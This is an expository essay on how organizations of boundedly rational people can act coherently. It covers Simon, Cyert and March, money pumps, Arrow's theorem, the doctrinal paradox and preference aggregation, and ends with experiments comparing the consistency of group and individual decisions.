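# How organizations of boundedly rational people achieve coherent collective action

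## What would it mean for an organization to act coherently?

Organization theory is the study of how people act together in firms, public agencies, hospitals, armies and other lasting bodies. One of its older puzzles is that such bodies often behave as if they had a purpose of their own. A carmaker buys steel, sets prices, opens one plant and closes another, and journalists describe the company as they would a person, saying that it wants a share of the Indian market or prefers debt to new shares. Yet the thousands of people who do the work have little time to think about most of what the company does. Each knows a small part, many change their minds, and they want different things from the firm and from one another.

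Much of economics answers the puzzle by assuming that the firm is a single decision-maker that maximizes profit. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March developed a different answer, in which order comes from structure, meaning who decides what, on which information and by which rules. Judging between them requires care with the word "coherent", which has an exact meaning for one person and several looser ones for an organization.

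### Limited minds

Simon started from bounded rationality, which means choosing sensibly with limited attention, knowledge and computing power. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), contrasts it with the classical model of choice, in which the chooser knows every available option, can work out what will follow from each, is certain how to value those consequences, now and later, and can compare them all on one scale, however different they are. Real people can't do this even in chess. Gregory Wheeler's *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Simon's point that a player who wanted to calculate the best move exactly would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

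Simon proposed that people instead satisfice, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough. An option is good enough if it reaches their aspiration level, the result they count as satisfactory. For example, a house seller whose aspiration level is $300,000 turns down offers of $280,000 and $290,000, then accepts one of $310,000. An economist can redescribe this as maximizing with search costs, and Simon himself published such a model of a house sale in 1956. But the seller would then have to estimate the chance of a better offer and the cost of each further week of waiting, which takes more calculation. The satisficer needs only the aspiration level. It changes with experience, rising when good offers are plentiful and falling when they are scarce, and Simon allowed that in the long run these changes might lead to the same choices as full optimization.

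In the short run, a boundedly rational person's choices need not be coherent. Suppose a seller takes the first acceptable offer and so never sees one of $340,000 that would have come a week later. If the two offers had come in the opposite order, the same seller would have taken the $340,000. Someone who could compare all the offers at once would make the same choice whatever their order.

### Coherence in one person

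A person's choices are coherent when a single consistent set of preferences could explain them all. The best-known requirement is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a story about someone whose preferences are inconsistent. In 1955 a dean offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000. An associate professorship would pay $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. The academic cares about rank when the difference in pay is small and about pay when it is large, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean lets him pay $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The academic has agreed to every swap, but he ends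 up with his original contract and $60 less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent with inconsistent preferences accepts one by one and that leaves it with a sure loss.

Someone who sees the whole series coming can escape it the first time, by taking the assistant post and refusing to go on. Gustafsson answers with a different series, which works on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship for good for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer the associate post in exchange, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the assistant post because he prefers it to the full professorship. Refusing the middle offer would therefore make him an assistant professor, and he would rather be an associate, so he would accept it. Refusing the opening offer would therefore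 make him an associate professor, and he would rather be a full professor, even at a cost of $20. He pays, although he could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Independence is a further requirement that, unlike transitivity, applies only to risky options. If someone prefers one prospect to another, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome should not reverse the preference. Suppose you would rather have $1 million for certain than an even chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave you with nothing. Suppose you would also rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since you might end up with nothing either way. Many people find both choices natural, but together they violate independence. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance that either option is replaced by nothing,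 which reduces the certain $1 million to a two-in-three chance and the even chance of $3 million to one in three.

Someone who satisfies transitivity and independence, together with two more technical conditions, acts as if maximizing expected utility. That is the probability-weighted average of the values of an option's outcomes:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Here each p is the probability of an outcome o, and u(o) is a number for how much the person values that outcome. The numbers come from the person's choices among gambles. If you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and the worst gamble you would accept in exchange for Bangkok gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, then Bangkok is worth 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. No such numbers exist for the person with the two preferences about millions, because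 if getting nothing is worth 0, the first preference requires $3 million to be worth less than twice as much as $1 million, and the second requires it to be worth more than twice as much.

The two technical conditions are completeness (the person can rank any two options) and continuity (roughly, no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain). *There are no coherence theorems* points out that all four conditions are necessary for representing an agent as an expected-utility maximizer. Whether rationality also requires all four is disputed, especially in the case of completeness. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in having no view on how two very different things compare.

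### Coherence in an organization

Cyert and March doubted that organizations have preferences. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) treats this line as central to their work. One can still ask whether a single consistent chooser could have produced an organization's conduct. That would require the organization's choices to be consistent over time, its parts to make the same tradeoffs, and its members' actions to fit together.

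An organization can coordinate its work and follow consistent rules over time but still act incoherently. Suppose a company builds bicycles with frames from a northern plant and wheels from a southern one. The wheels fit the frames, and the trucks arrive on the right days. Each plant manager has also followed the same rule about safety spending for ten years. But the northern manager pays for any measure that costs less than $200,000 per injury prevented, while the southern manager stops at $50,000. Last year the northern plant spent $180,000 on a machine guard that prevents one injury, and the southern plant turned down three measures that would each have prevented an injury for $60,000. The company could have prevented three injuries instead of one with the same money, so its spending was wasteful whatever value it places on preventing an injury.

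Simon found a real case of this kind in Milwaukee in 1934–35, when he studied the city's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the program's aims, and neither seemed to want more power, but they quarreled over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. Simon had learned from economics books that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because no one had a measure of what either kind of spending produced, and the two men had different ideas of what a playground was. The public works administrator saw a green oasis in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw a place where children play under adult guidance. So the parts of an organization can make different tradeoffs even when no one is being selfish.

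If the bicycle company's head office gives both plants the same ceiling of $100,000 per injury, their tradeoffs match, but the company can still act incoherently. The board may contradict itself over time. In March it sells a warehouse for $400,000 because it wants cash, in September it buys the warehouse back for $450,000 because it wants space, and the next spring it sells it again, although the market hasn't changed and the staff carry out every order perfectly. Or the board may be consistent and both plants may respect the ceiling every year, but the north plant builds frames for 26-inch wheels while the south plant makes 28-inch wheels.

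An organization can change its preferences over time and still be coherent. The conditions behind expected utility apply to preferences at a single moment, and Wheeler notes that a person who wants one thing today and another tomorrow has not violated them. Similarly, a company can drop a product when customers stop buying it without being incoherent. The warehouse case differs because the board reverses itself without having learned anything, and pays for it each time.

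Coherence also doesn't guarantee success or virtue. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe the theory of consistent preference as a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside whether an agent's desires are appropriate and its beliefs reasonable. If the bicycle company's managers all believe, on poor evidence, that demand is about to triple, they can expand in line with that belief and go bankrupt. They can also consistently sell frames that they know will crack. A rival whose plants disagree about safety spending may still outsell them because its bicycles are better.

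### The Carnegie school

The Carnegie school studies organizations through decision-making under bounded rationality. Simon, March and Cyert began this work together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* traces its beginnings to the Ford Foundation, which wanted to build a broad behavioral social science in the late 1940s and early 1950s and put much of its effort into Carnegie's new business school. The first dean, George Leland Bach, looked for economists who had applied theory to real situations. Some of the group's colleagues held very different views. John Muth, for example, is known for the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people make the best forecasts their information allows.

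*Administrative Behavior* (1947), the first of the school's three main books, is older than the business school. Its theme is the problem raised by the Milwaukee case, which Simon had written up for an undergraduate class. Simon wrote that if human rationality had no limits, administrative theory "would be barren", since it would consist of the advice to pick the best alternative (quoted in Simonsen's introduction to the book). Because rationality is limited, people need organizations to help them decide. Simon defined an organization as a pattern of communications and relations among people. This pattern gives each member much of the information and many of the goals and assumptions that go into a decision, which he called decision premises, along with stable expectations about what everyone else will do. A clerk who could never work out the right policy alone can still act well, because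 other people have already settled most of the question.

*Organizations* (1958), by March and Simon, began as an inventory of what political science, sociology, economics and social psychology had established about organizations, which hardly existed as a field of study. Its main thesis, which generalizes the earlier book, is that the basic features of organizations derive from the limits of human thinking, which force people to work with simplified models of their problems. Cyert and March then applied this approach to economics. Their attempt to improve models of how firms set prices in markets with few sellers led to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which the firm is a coalition of groups with different goals that bargain, learn and follow standard procedures. *Reflections on Cyert and March* (2008) records that parts of that picture later entered mainstream work on the firm,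 notably transaction cost economics and evolutionary theory.

Cohen (2007), in *Administrative Behavior: Laying the Foundations for Cyert and March*, reads Cyert and March's 1963 book as the culmination of what Simon had started. Gibbons, an economist and former student of March's, sees a larger break between Simon and March. Simon's work on bounded rationality led him to ask why organizations are more rational than their members, while March's work on conflict of interest led him to ask why they are less rational.

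Simon's question makes most sense where everyone wants the same result and the difficulty is finding and sharing information. Critics have complained that he took such agreement too much for granted. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, a 2019 essay on the 1947 book, objects that Simon expects members to direct their behavior toward "organization objectives" and so assumes what a theory should explain. The complaint is fair to the book's main argument, but Simon did raise conflicts of interest between units when he discussed loyalty to the organization, and the commentary he added later allows for power and politics.

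Both questions can apply to the same firm. No one at the bicycle company could plan a year's production alone, but the company does it every year by combining a sales forecast from one office, stock figures from another and a timetable from a third. The sales staff want plenty of bicycles in stock, so they forecast 12,000 when they expect 10,000. The production manager knows their habits and plans for 9,000. The plan is far better than any one employee could have made alone, but it relies on a worse sales figure than the sales staff's private estimate. Cyert and March expected people to bias the information they pass on when a decision depends on it, and recipients to adjust for the bias. Gibbons concludes that the net effect has to be worked out for each setting, and that if he could keep only one of the two questions, he would keep March's. Conflict, after all, can make a group look confused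 even when no member is. For example, people who each rank three options consistently can still, by majority vote, prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

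## Why can't an organization simply add up its members' preferences?

Managers who disagree could still try to make their company act as a single, consistent decision-maker by combining their preferences, for example in a vote. Research on business strategy usually skips this step and treats the firm as an actor with preferences of its own. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, instead set out to derive a firm's utility function from its members' preferences and the structure that combines them. Such a function does not always exist, even when every member's preferences are perfectly coherent.

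### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose the bicycle company's three directors can fund only one project: a new factory, an advertising campaign or the early repayment of a loan. Anna ranks them factory, advertising, loan. Ben ranks them advertising, loan, factory, and Carla ranks them loan, factory, advertising. Anna and Carla outvote Ben to put the factory above advertising. Anna and Ben put advertising above the loan, and Ben and Carla put the loan above the factory. Whichever project the board picks, two of the three directors would vote to replace it with the same alternative. If each change of plan carried a fee, the board could be caught in a money pump, paying for one change after another until it returned to its original plan, which none of the directors would do if deciding alone.

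The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They occur only when people disagree in a particular pattern. Without ties, three directors can rank three projects in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Real preferences also aren't random. *Perspectives on Preference Aggregation* (2009), a review of the research, concludes that evidence from psychology qualifies the view that coherent democratic decisions are mathematically impossible.

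Disagreement can also look like confusion to someone who sees only the totals. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalyzes a snack experiment in which 84% of choices favored KitKat over M&M's and 58% favored M&M's over fruit snacks, but only 61% favored KitKat over fruit snacks. In standard models of a single, somewhat erratic chooser, the last figure should be the highest, because KitKat and fruit snacks are furthest apart in value. But a population with fixed, consistent rankings could produce exactly these numbers if 39% of its members always put fruit snacks first.

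### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better than majority voting. He considered every possible way of turning members' rankings into a group ranking, and set conditions that a good one should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form, which in plain words is as follows:

- The procedure works whatever rankings the members happen to have.
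- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. With only two, majority voting meets them all. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a changed vote break a tie (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

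Arrow's condition about pairs of options is the most controversial. Suppose three managers rank four suppliers, and each supplier gets four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last. One manager ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first manager moves B to the bottom of the list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The method therefore violates the condition and lets the first manager gain by lying. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the method in the eighteenth century, reportedly answered that he had meant it for honest people.

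Arrow's procedures also use very little information, since a ranking leaves out how good each option is. If the managers instead grade every supplier as excellent, good or poor, and the company ranks suppliers by their middle grade, it can satisfy all five conditions, restated for grades. This works only if the managers mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards might differ greatly, the grades provide no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

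### Votes on facts

Groups can contradict themselves about facts as well. In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a three-judge court deciding a contract case. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
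| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore loses if the judges vote on the premises but wins if they vote directly on liability. An investment committee faces the same problem when a new plant will be profitable only if demand grows and a competitor stays out.

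This is the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalized it to groups that must judge several connected questions. They proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, decide every question by the same rule using only the members' answers to that question, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, distinguishes this wider problem, the discursive dilemma, from the court's original one, and traces the current theory to List and Pettit's version.

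List and Pettit nevertheless think that groups can be agents. On their account, an agent has beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly rationally, and an organization can do that if its members stop settling each question in isolation. The court could vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. Or the members could vote on each question as it comes up, compare the answer with the group's earlier decisions, and revise one or the other if they conflict. Either way, counting the judges' opinions about liability is not enough to determine the court's view. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent has attitudes of its own, although these depend entirely on what the members think and do. One can accept either procedure without being convinced by that conclusion, since the judges still do all the voting and revising.

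To be consistent, the court must overrule a majority of its judges on at least one question. If it votes on the premises, it orders the defendant to pay, although two of the three judges think this is wrong. If it votes first on what the contract forbade and then on liability, it must deny that the defendant did the act, although two judges believe the defendant did.

### Adding up utilities

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 seems more promising for anyone who wants to add up preferences. Suppose every member maximizes expected utility, the group does too, and they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, and prefers one whenever they all prefer it. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

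U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Expected utility is an average, so each member values an even chance of two outcomes at exactly halfway between the values of those outcomes, and the group must do the same. Because the group is indifferent whenever every member is, its utility can depend only on theirs. The only way to combine the members' utilities that always preserves the halfway point is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results.

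Harsanyi's conditions don't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. The scale of each person's utility numbers is arbitrary, so doubling all of Anna's numbers has the same effect as doubling her weight. Someone has to decide how large a gain for Anna makes up for a given loss to Ben. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of preferences doesn't remove Arrow's problem unless the measurements can be compared between people.

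The theorem also fails when members have different beliefs. For example, two product managers might each value a full development budget at 10, half of it at 6 and none at 0. They can either split the budget or run a sales trial whose winner gets all of it. Each is 80% sure of winning, so each values the trial at 8 and prefers it to the split. If the company weights the managers equally and uses a single probability p that the first one wins, the trial is worth 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10 for any p, while the split is worth 6 + 6 = 12. The company therefore chooses the split, even though both managers prefer the trial.

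Unequal weights could fix this decision, but not the general problem. Mongin proved in the 1990s that, under certain conditions, members' differing probabilities can't be combined into a shared one. It isn't obvious that this should concern the company here, since the managers agree on the trial only because they disagree about who will win it, and they can't both be right.

### Different degrees of patience

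Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, found a similar difficulty with time. Each member in their model has a discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit received a period later. Suppose a group gives equal weight to two members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and must choose between 10 units now and 14 next period. The impatient member values the 14 at 7 and the patient member at 12.6. The average is 9.8, so the group takes the 10.

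If both payments are moved one period further away, the 10 is worth 5 to one member and 9 to the other, an average of 7. The 14 is worth 3.5 and 11.34, an average of 7.42, so the group plans to wait for it. But one period later, the group faces its original choice and takes the 10. Neither member has changed their mind, since the impatient one wants the 10 in both cases and the patient one wants the 14.

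The group changes its mind because distant payments matter so little to the impatient member that the patient one dominates the average. The group's discount factor is 0.70 between now and the next period, about 0.76 for the following period and 0.81 for the one after, and it keeps rising toward 0.9. Jackson and Yariv proved that the problem extends beyond averages. If members' discount factors differ, any smooth group utility function that respects unanimous preferences must be time-inconsistent, unless it follows one member. The published version (2015) adds that voting methods without a dictator produce intransitive choices. The 2011 version also reports laboratory experiments in which people chose payments for others who differed in patience. Three-quarters of them leaned toward early payments in this inconsistent way, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

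Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv tacitly assume that a group must judge the future the same way at every date. A group can keep to its plans if it lets its members' weights change. In the example, the weights start equal and then shift to about 0.36 for the impatient member and 0.64 for the patient one. In the next period, waiting for the 14 is worth 10.6, so the group waits.

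Millner and Heal argue that the shifting weights are fair to the impatient member. They imagine twins of 60 who inherit a fortune in equal shares, one of whom is impatient and spends hers much faster. A planner who gave the twins equal weight again after ten years would want to take money from the one who saved. The shifting weights prevent this because they preserve the original division. The argument suits partners who agree on a plan at the start, but it suits a board less well because its members change and each normally keeps one vote.

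### Committees in which everyone has a veto

One response to Arrow is to require transitivity only of the group's strict preferences, not of its ties. Allan Gibbard proved that any procedure that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions gives a veto to everyone in some set of members. The group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in that set does, and never when anyone in it prefers the reverse.

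John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that a committee of this kind can be coherent in one important sense without having a utility function. Suppose two people share a pizza and must both agree to any change. One cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. They would trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, but once they have one topping, they won't swap it for the other. The pair has incomplete preferences rather than being indifferent between the toppings, since an indifferent chooser would swap for any small bonus.

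No one can money-pump this committee. Its members approve only changes that leave neither of them worse off, so no series of approved trades can bring them back to the same pizza with less money. Wentworth also argues that, conversely, any cycle-free preferences over a finite number of options match those of some committee whose members have vetoes. An organization that no one can exploit might therefore be several maximizers who can veto one another's choices.

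Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, accepts that such a committee can't be exploited but argues that it misses gains. In its example, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Offers of a new pizza arrive at random. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom or anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

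They could do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees to sometimes let mushroom become anchovy, and David agrees to sometimes let anchovy become pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. If each concession changes the outcome one time in ten, for example, one pizza in ten is pepperoni instead of mushroom, which suits them both. If they keep making such contracts wherever both can gain, the committee eventually has complete preferences and acts like a single maximizer.

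The argument is more convincing for organizations than for single minds, because two department heads can actually make a deal. But they must trust each other to keep it, and must also expect roughly the same offers. If John thinks that anchovy will come up constantly and David thinks it never will, there may be no probabilities that both accept, though they might be able to bet on their disagreement instead. Wentworth and his co-author point out that an outsider could charge for arranging such deals. So if vetoes persist, either someone has overlooked a profit or the deal costs more to make and enforce than it is worth.

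### Ways out

The bicycle company could let Anna decide alone. Its choices would then be as coherent as hers, and differences in belief or patience would no longer matter. But it would build the factory even if Ben and Carla both had good reasons against it, and every decision would wait for her limited attention.

A fixed agenda keeps all three directors involved and always produces a decision. If they vote first between advertising and the loan, and then between the winner and the factory, advertising wins the first vote and the factory wins the second. As long as everyone votes sincerely, the project that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order controls the result. But if Ben foresees the second vote, he can change the result by voting for the loan in the first round. He prefers advertising to the loan, but the loan will beat the factory, which he likes least. Anna then gets the loan,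 her last choice, even if she set the agenda to get the factory.

Cycles also disappear if the members' preferences are similar enough in structure. Suppose three department heads are setting the advertising budget, and their favorite figures are $2 million, $5 million and $9 million. If each head likes a budget less the further it is above or below their favorite, $5 million defeats every alternative, because two heads prefer it to anything smaller and two prefer it to anything larger. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters this pattern always gives a consistent majority ranking, with the middle voter's favorite at the top.

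A company can't count on its members' preferences fitting Black's pattern, though. Osborne (2025), in *Collective choice with privately-known preferences*, considers groups in which only the members know what they want. A reasonable procedure exists if, for every combination of preferences that might occur, some option would not lose a majority vote against any other, but generally not otherwise. Discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to Black's pattern. A company can also hire people who think alike, but it then loses disagreements that might have exposed a mistake. Even like-minded heads can end up in a cycle if they must also divide the budget between television and shop displays, because their favorites no longer lie along a single line.

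## Do groups decide more consistently than individuals?

The theorems about combining preferences show what can go wrong in a group, but not how often it does. Members of real groups also talk to each other, and a good argument may change someone's mind before the vote. Economists and psychologists have therefore given the same problems to people working alone and to small groups, usually of students. Groups do much better at some tasks and no better, or worse, at others. Much depends on whether a member who finds the right answer can show the others that it is right.

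### Separating votes from talk

A group's decisions can differ from its members' for two reasons. Counting votes can change the result even if nobody changes their mind (an aggregation effect), and discussion can change people's minds (a communication effect). *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment designed to separate these effects.

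In a laboratory experiment at Erasmus University Rotterdam, 156 students, divided into trios, chose between lotteries in three stages. In the first and third stages, everyone chose alone, without talking. In the second, 21 trios discussed each choice and decided by majority, 18 trios discussed it and had to agree unanimously, and 13 trios kept choosing alone as a control. Each student played one choice for real money, and if it was a group choice, all three members received the same amount.

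The researchers also simulated how each trio would have voted in the first stage, before anyone had talked. If the trio's real decisions later differ from this simulated vote by more than practice can explain, discussion probably caused the difference. A change that lasts into the third stage, when people choose alone again, also suggests that discussion changed their minds.

### Problems with a demonstrable answer

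In some of the choices, one lottery was better for anyone who wants more money. For example, lottery A gave a 20% chance of €35, a 5% chance of €30 and a 15% chance of €5. Lottery B gave a 25% chance of €35, a 10% chance of €10 and a 5% chance of €5. B is the same as A except that the €30 prize is raised to €35 and some of the €5 prizes are raised to €10, so economists say that B stochastically dominates A. But a student who compares only the amounts sees 35, 30 and 5 against 35, 10 and 5, and may well pick A. In more than half of the first-stage choices, students picked the dominated lottery.

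Under majority rule, the share of correct choices rose from 43% in the first stage to 64% in the second. Under unanimity it rose from 32% to 49%. The control trios, who only got more practice, went from 43% to 49%.

Baillon and colleagues credit both voting and talk with the improvement, but their first-stage figures suggest that talk accounted for most of it. A majority vote amplifies the majority's view, and most people were wrong. In the trios that later had to be unanimous, a silent vote in the first stage would have picked the better lottery only 22% of the time, compared with 32% for their members individually. In nearly 40% of the groups, someone explained why one lottery was better than the other. Only these groups beat the control, and their members still chose better when they were alone again. However, the researchers couldn't assign good arguments at random, and the majority-rule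 trios that produced them had already been doing better in the first stage.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, set a harder problem, in which students had to learn from evidence. A computer picked one of two equally likely layouts of face-down cards. In one layout, the left side of the screen had four black cards and two white ones, and the right side had six black ones. In the other, the left side had two black cards and four white ones, and the right side had six white ones. A student drew a card from the left, returned it, learned which color would win money, and then drew again from either side. A student whose first card was the winning color should switch to the right, where the chance of winning is 6/9, compared with 5/9 on the left. Otherwise, the student should stay on the left, where the chance is 4/9, compared with 3/9 on the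 right.

Students working alone chose the wrong side 29% of the time, pairs 24% and trios 9%. Trios did better than both by more than chance could explain, but the gap between individuals and pairs could be due to chance. The researchers also offered a direct choice, without the cards, between a 5/9 and a 6/9 chance of $2. Nine of 104 individuals, two of 66 pairs and none of 21 trios took the worse chance.

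Psychologists say "truth wins" when one member who has the answer can convince the rest of the group. Charness and colleagues used the results for individuals and pairs to estimate that trios would err about 20% of the time if this were the only benefit of working together. The trios erred only half as often, which suggests that discussion also helped groups in which nobody knew the answer at the start.

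David Moshman and Molly Geil found a larger gap in 1998 with a well-known logic puzzle, the selection task. Four cards show, say, E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Only 9% of individuals solved the puzzle, but 75% of groups of five or six did. At the individual success rate, only about four groups in ten would include anyone who could solve it alone, which means many groups must have worked out the answer by talking.

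Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested whether groups decide more slowly than individuals, in experiments closer to the work of a real committee. In one, students acted as central bankers and adjusted an interest rate to steer a simulated economy. In another, students judged the contents of an urn from the balls drawn. Charness and colleagues report that the groups in both experiments decided as quickly as individuals and did better on average.

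### Right answers that no one can prove

Discussion can make decisions worse when the correct answer is hard to defend. In *Does consultation improve decision-making?*, Isopi, Nosenzo and Starmer (2014) showed 342 students two paintings, one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky. They asked the students which artist had made each painting and paid them £1.50 per correct answer. 72 students answered alone, while the other 270 first chatted online for five minutes in groups of six and then answered privately.

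Of the people who answered alone, 29% got both paintings wrong, compared with 51% of those who had chatted. The share who got both right was almost the same (38% and 36%), so the chat mostly lowered the scores of people who would otherwise have got one right. Members of groups that reached full agreement rated the chat's helpfulness 6.6 out of 10, compared with 2.4 in groups without a majority. But people who sided with a majority earned less than those who had worked alone. Every group saw the same two paintings, so the effect might have been smaller or absent with others.

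Groups can also go wrong even when their members have all the necessary facts between them. Suppose the bicycle company's three directors, Anna, Ben and Carla, must choose a new plant manager. One candidate has four strong points, and all three directors know about all four. The other has six, but each director knows about only two, and no two directors know about the same ones. Each director therefore sees four strong points against two and prefers the weaker candidate. A vote can't correct the mistake because it would be unanimous, so the directors have to tell one another what they know.

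Groups often fail to do this. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus first created such situations, now called hidden profiles, in 1985, and found that people spend much of the discussion on what everyone already knows. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all the information. The directors in the example are consistent, since they all rank the candidates the same way, but someone who saw their separate notes would have chosen the other candidate.

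### Attitudes to risk

Expected utility theory allows any attitude to risk but requires a person's choices to be consistent. Baillon and colleagues tested this consistency with pairs of choices of a kind that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953. One choice was between €8 for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of €25 and a 60% chance of €8. Both options include at least a 60% chance of €8. The other choice replaced that shared part with nothing, leaving a 40% chance of €8 against a 20% chance of €25. Someone who maximizes expected utility picks the safer option in both choices or the riskier option in both. About half of the students' first-stage answers passed this test, and groups did no better than the control under either voting rule.

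Another set of choices had the same structure as the earlier example about $1 million and $3 million. Students chose between a modest sum for certain and a good chance of a larger one, and then between the same two sums with both chances cut to a quarter. Again about half of the first-stage answers were consistent, while in 41% the student took the certain sum in the first choice and the larger, less likely sum in the second. When groups decided, the share of answers that were safe in both choices fell by 19 percentage points compared with the control, and the share with the inconsistent pattern rose by 16 points under majority rule and 14 under unanimity. The groups' answers didn't differ from the simulated votes, and the shift disappeared when the students chose alone again, so the added inconsistency came from combining the votes rather than from a change in anyone's preferences.

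Baillon and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Suppose 30% of people always play safe, 30% always take the risk, and 40% switch, playing safe when one option is a certain sum and taking the risk when both options are long shots. Then 60% of people are consistent. In a group of three with one member of each type, the safe member and the risk-taker always disagree, so the switcher decides the majority vote and the group switches, even though two of its three members never do.

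To find out how often this happens, start with the trios that don't switch. A trio takes the risk when it could have a certain sum only if at least two members are risk-takers, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

By the same calculation, 21.6% of trios have at least two members who always play safe, so these trios play safe with the long shots too. No trio can be in both groups, so the remaining 100 − 21.6 − 21.6 = 56.8% of trios switch. As with majority cycles, the vote is inconsistent even though most of the members are consistent.

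Voting can also make a group look more consistent than its members. Suppose 40% of people choose the safe option both times, 30% switch in the usual direction and 30% switch in the opposite one. Only 40% of individuals are consistent, but 56.8% of trios voting by majority choose the safe option both times, because the two kinds of switchers often cancel each other out.

Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, tested whether pairs of people choose consistently between two gambles when the chances of winning both shrink in the same proportion. Their subjects chose alone, then in pairs, then alone again. The pairs were inconsistent in very nearly the same pattern as individuals, and with one exception, deciding together did not make people more consistent afterwards.

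*Teams Take the Better Risks* (Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh, 1999) compared 16 students with 16 teams of three at the University of Bonn. On the same kind of choices, 4 individuals and 2 teams were fully consistent. In another test, people often chose the safer of two bets but demanded a higher price for the riskier one; 5 individuals and 1 team never did this. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A later version of the paper, by Rockenbach, Sadrieh and Mathauschek, also concludes that teams come hardly any closer to expected utility than individuals. The undergraduate thesis *Joint Decisions and the Allais Paradox* found that pairs violated expected utility less often than individuals, but it relied on short surveys about small hypothetical sums.

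The Bonn teams did choose more consistently than individuals when the inconsistency was easy to point out. One choice was between 300 for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of 500 and a 60% chance of 250. In a later choice, subjects first received 500, then had to either give up 200 or take a gamble with a 40% chance of losing nothing and a 60% chance of losing 250. Both choices offer the same final amounts, but seven of the 16 individuals gambled in only one of them. None of the teams did. One member doing the subtraction out loud may be enough to prevent the mistake.

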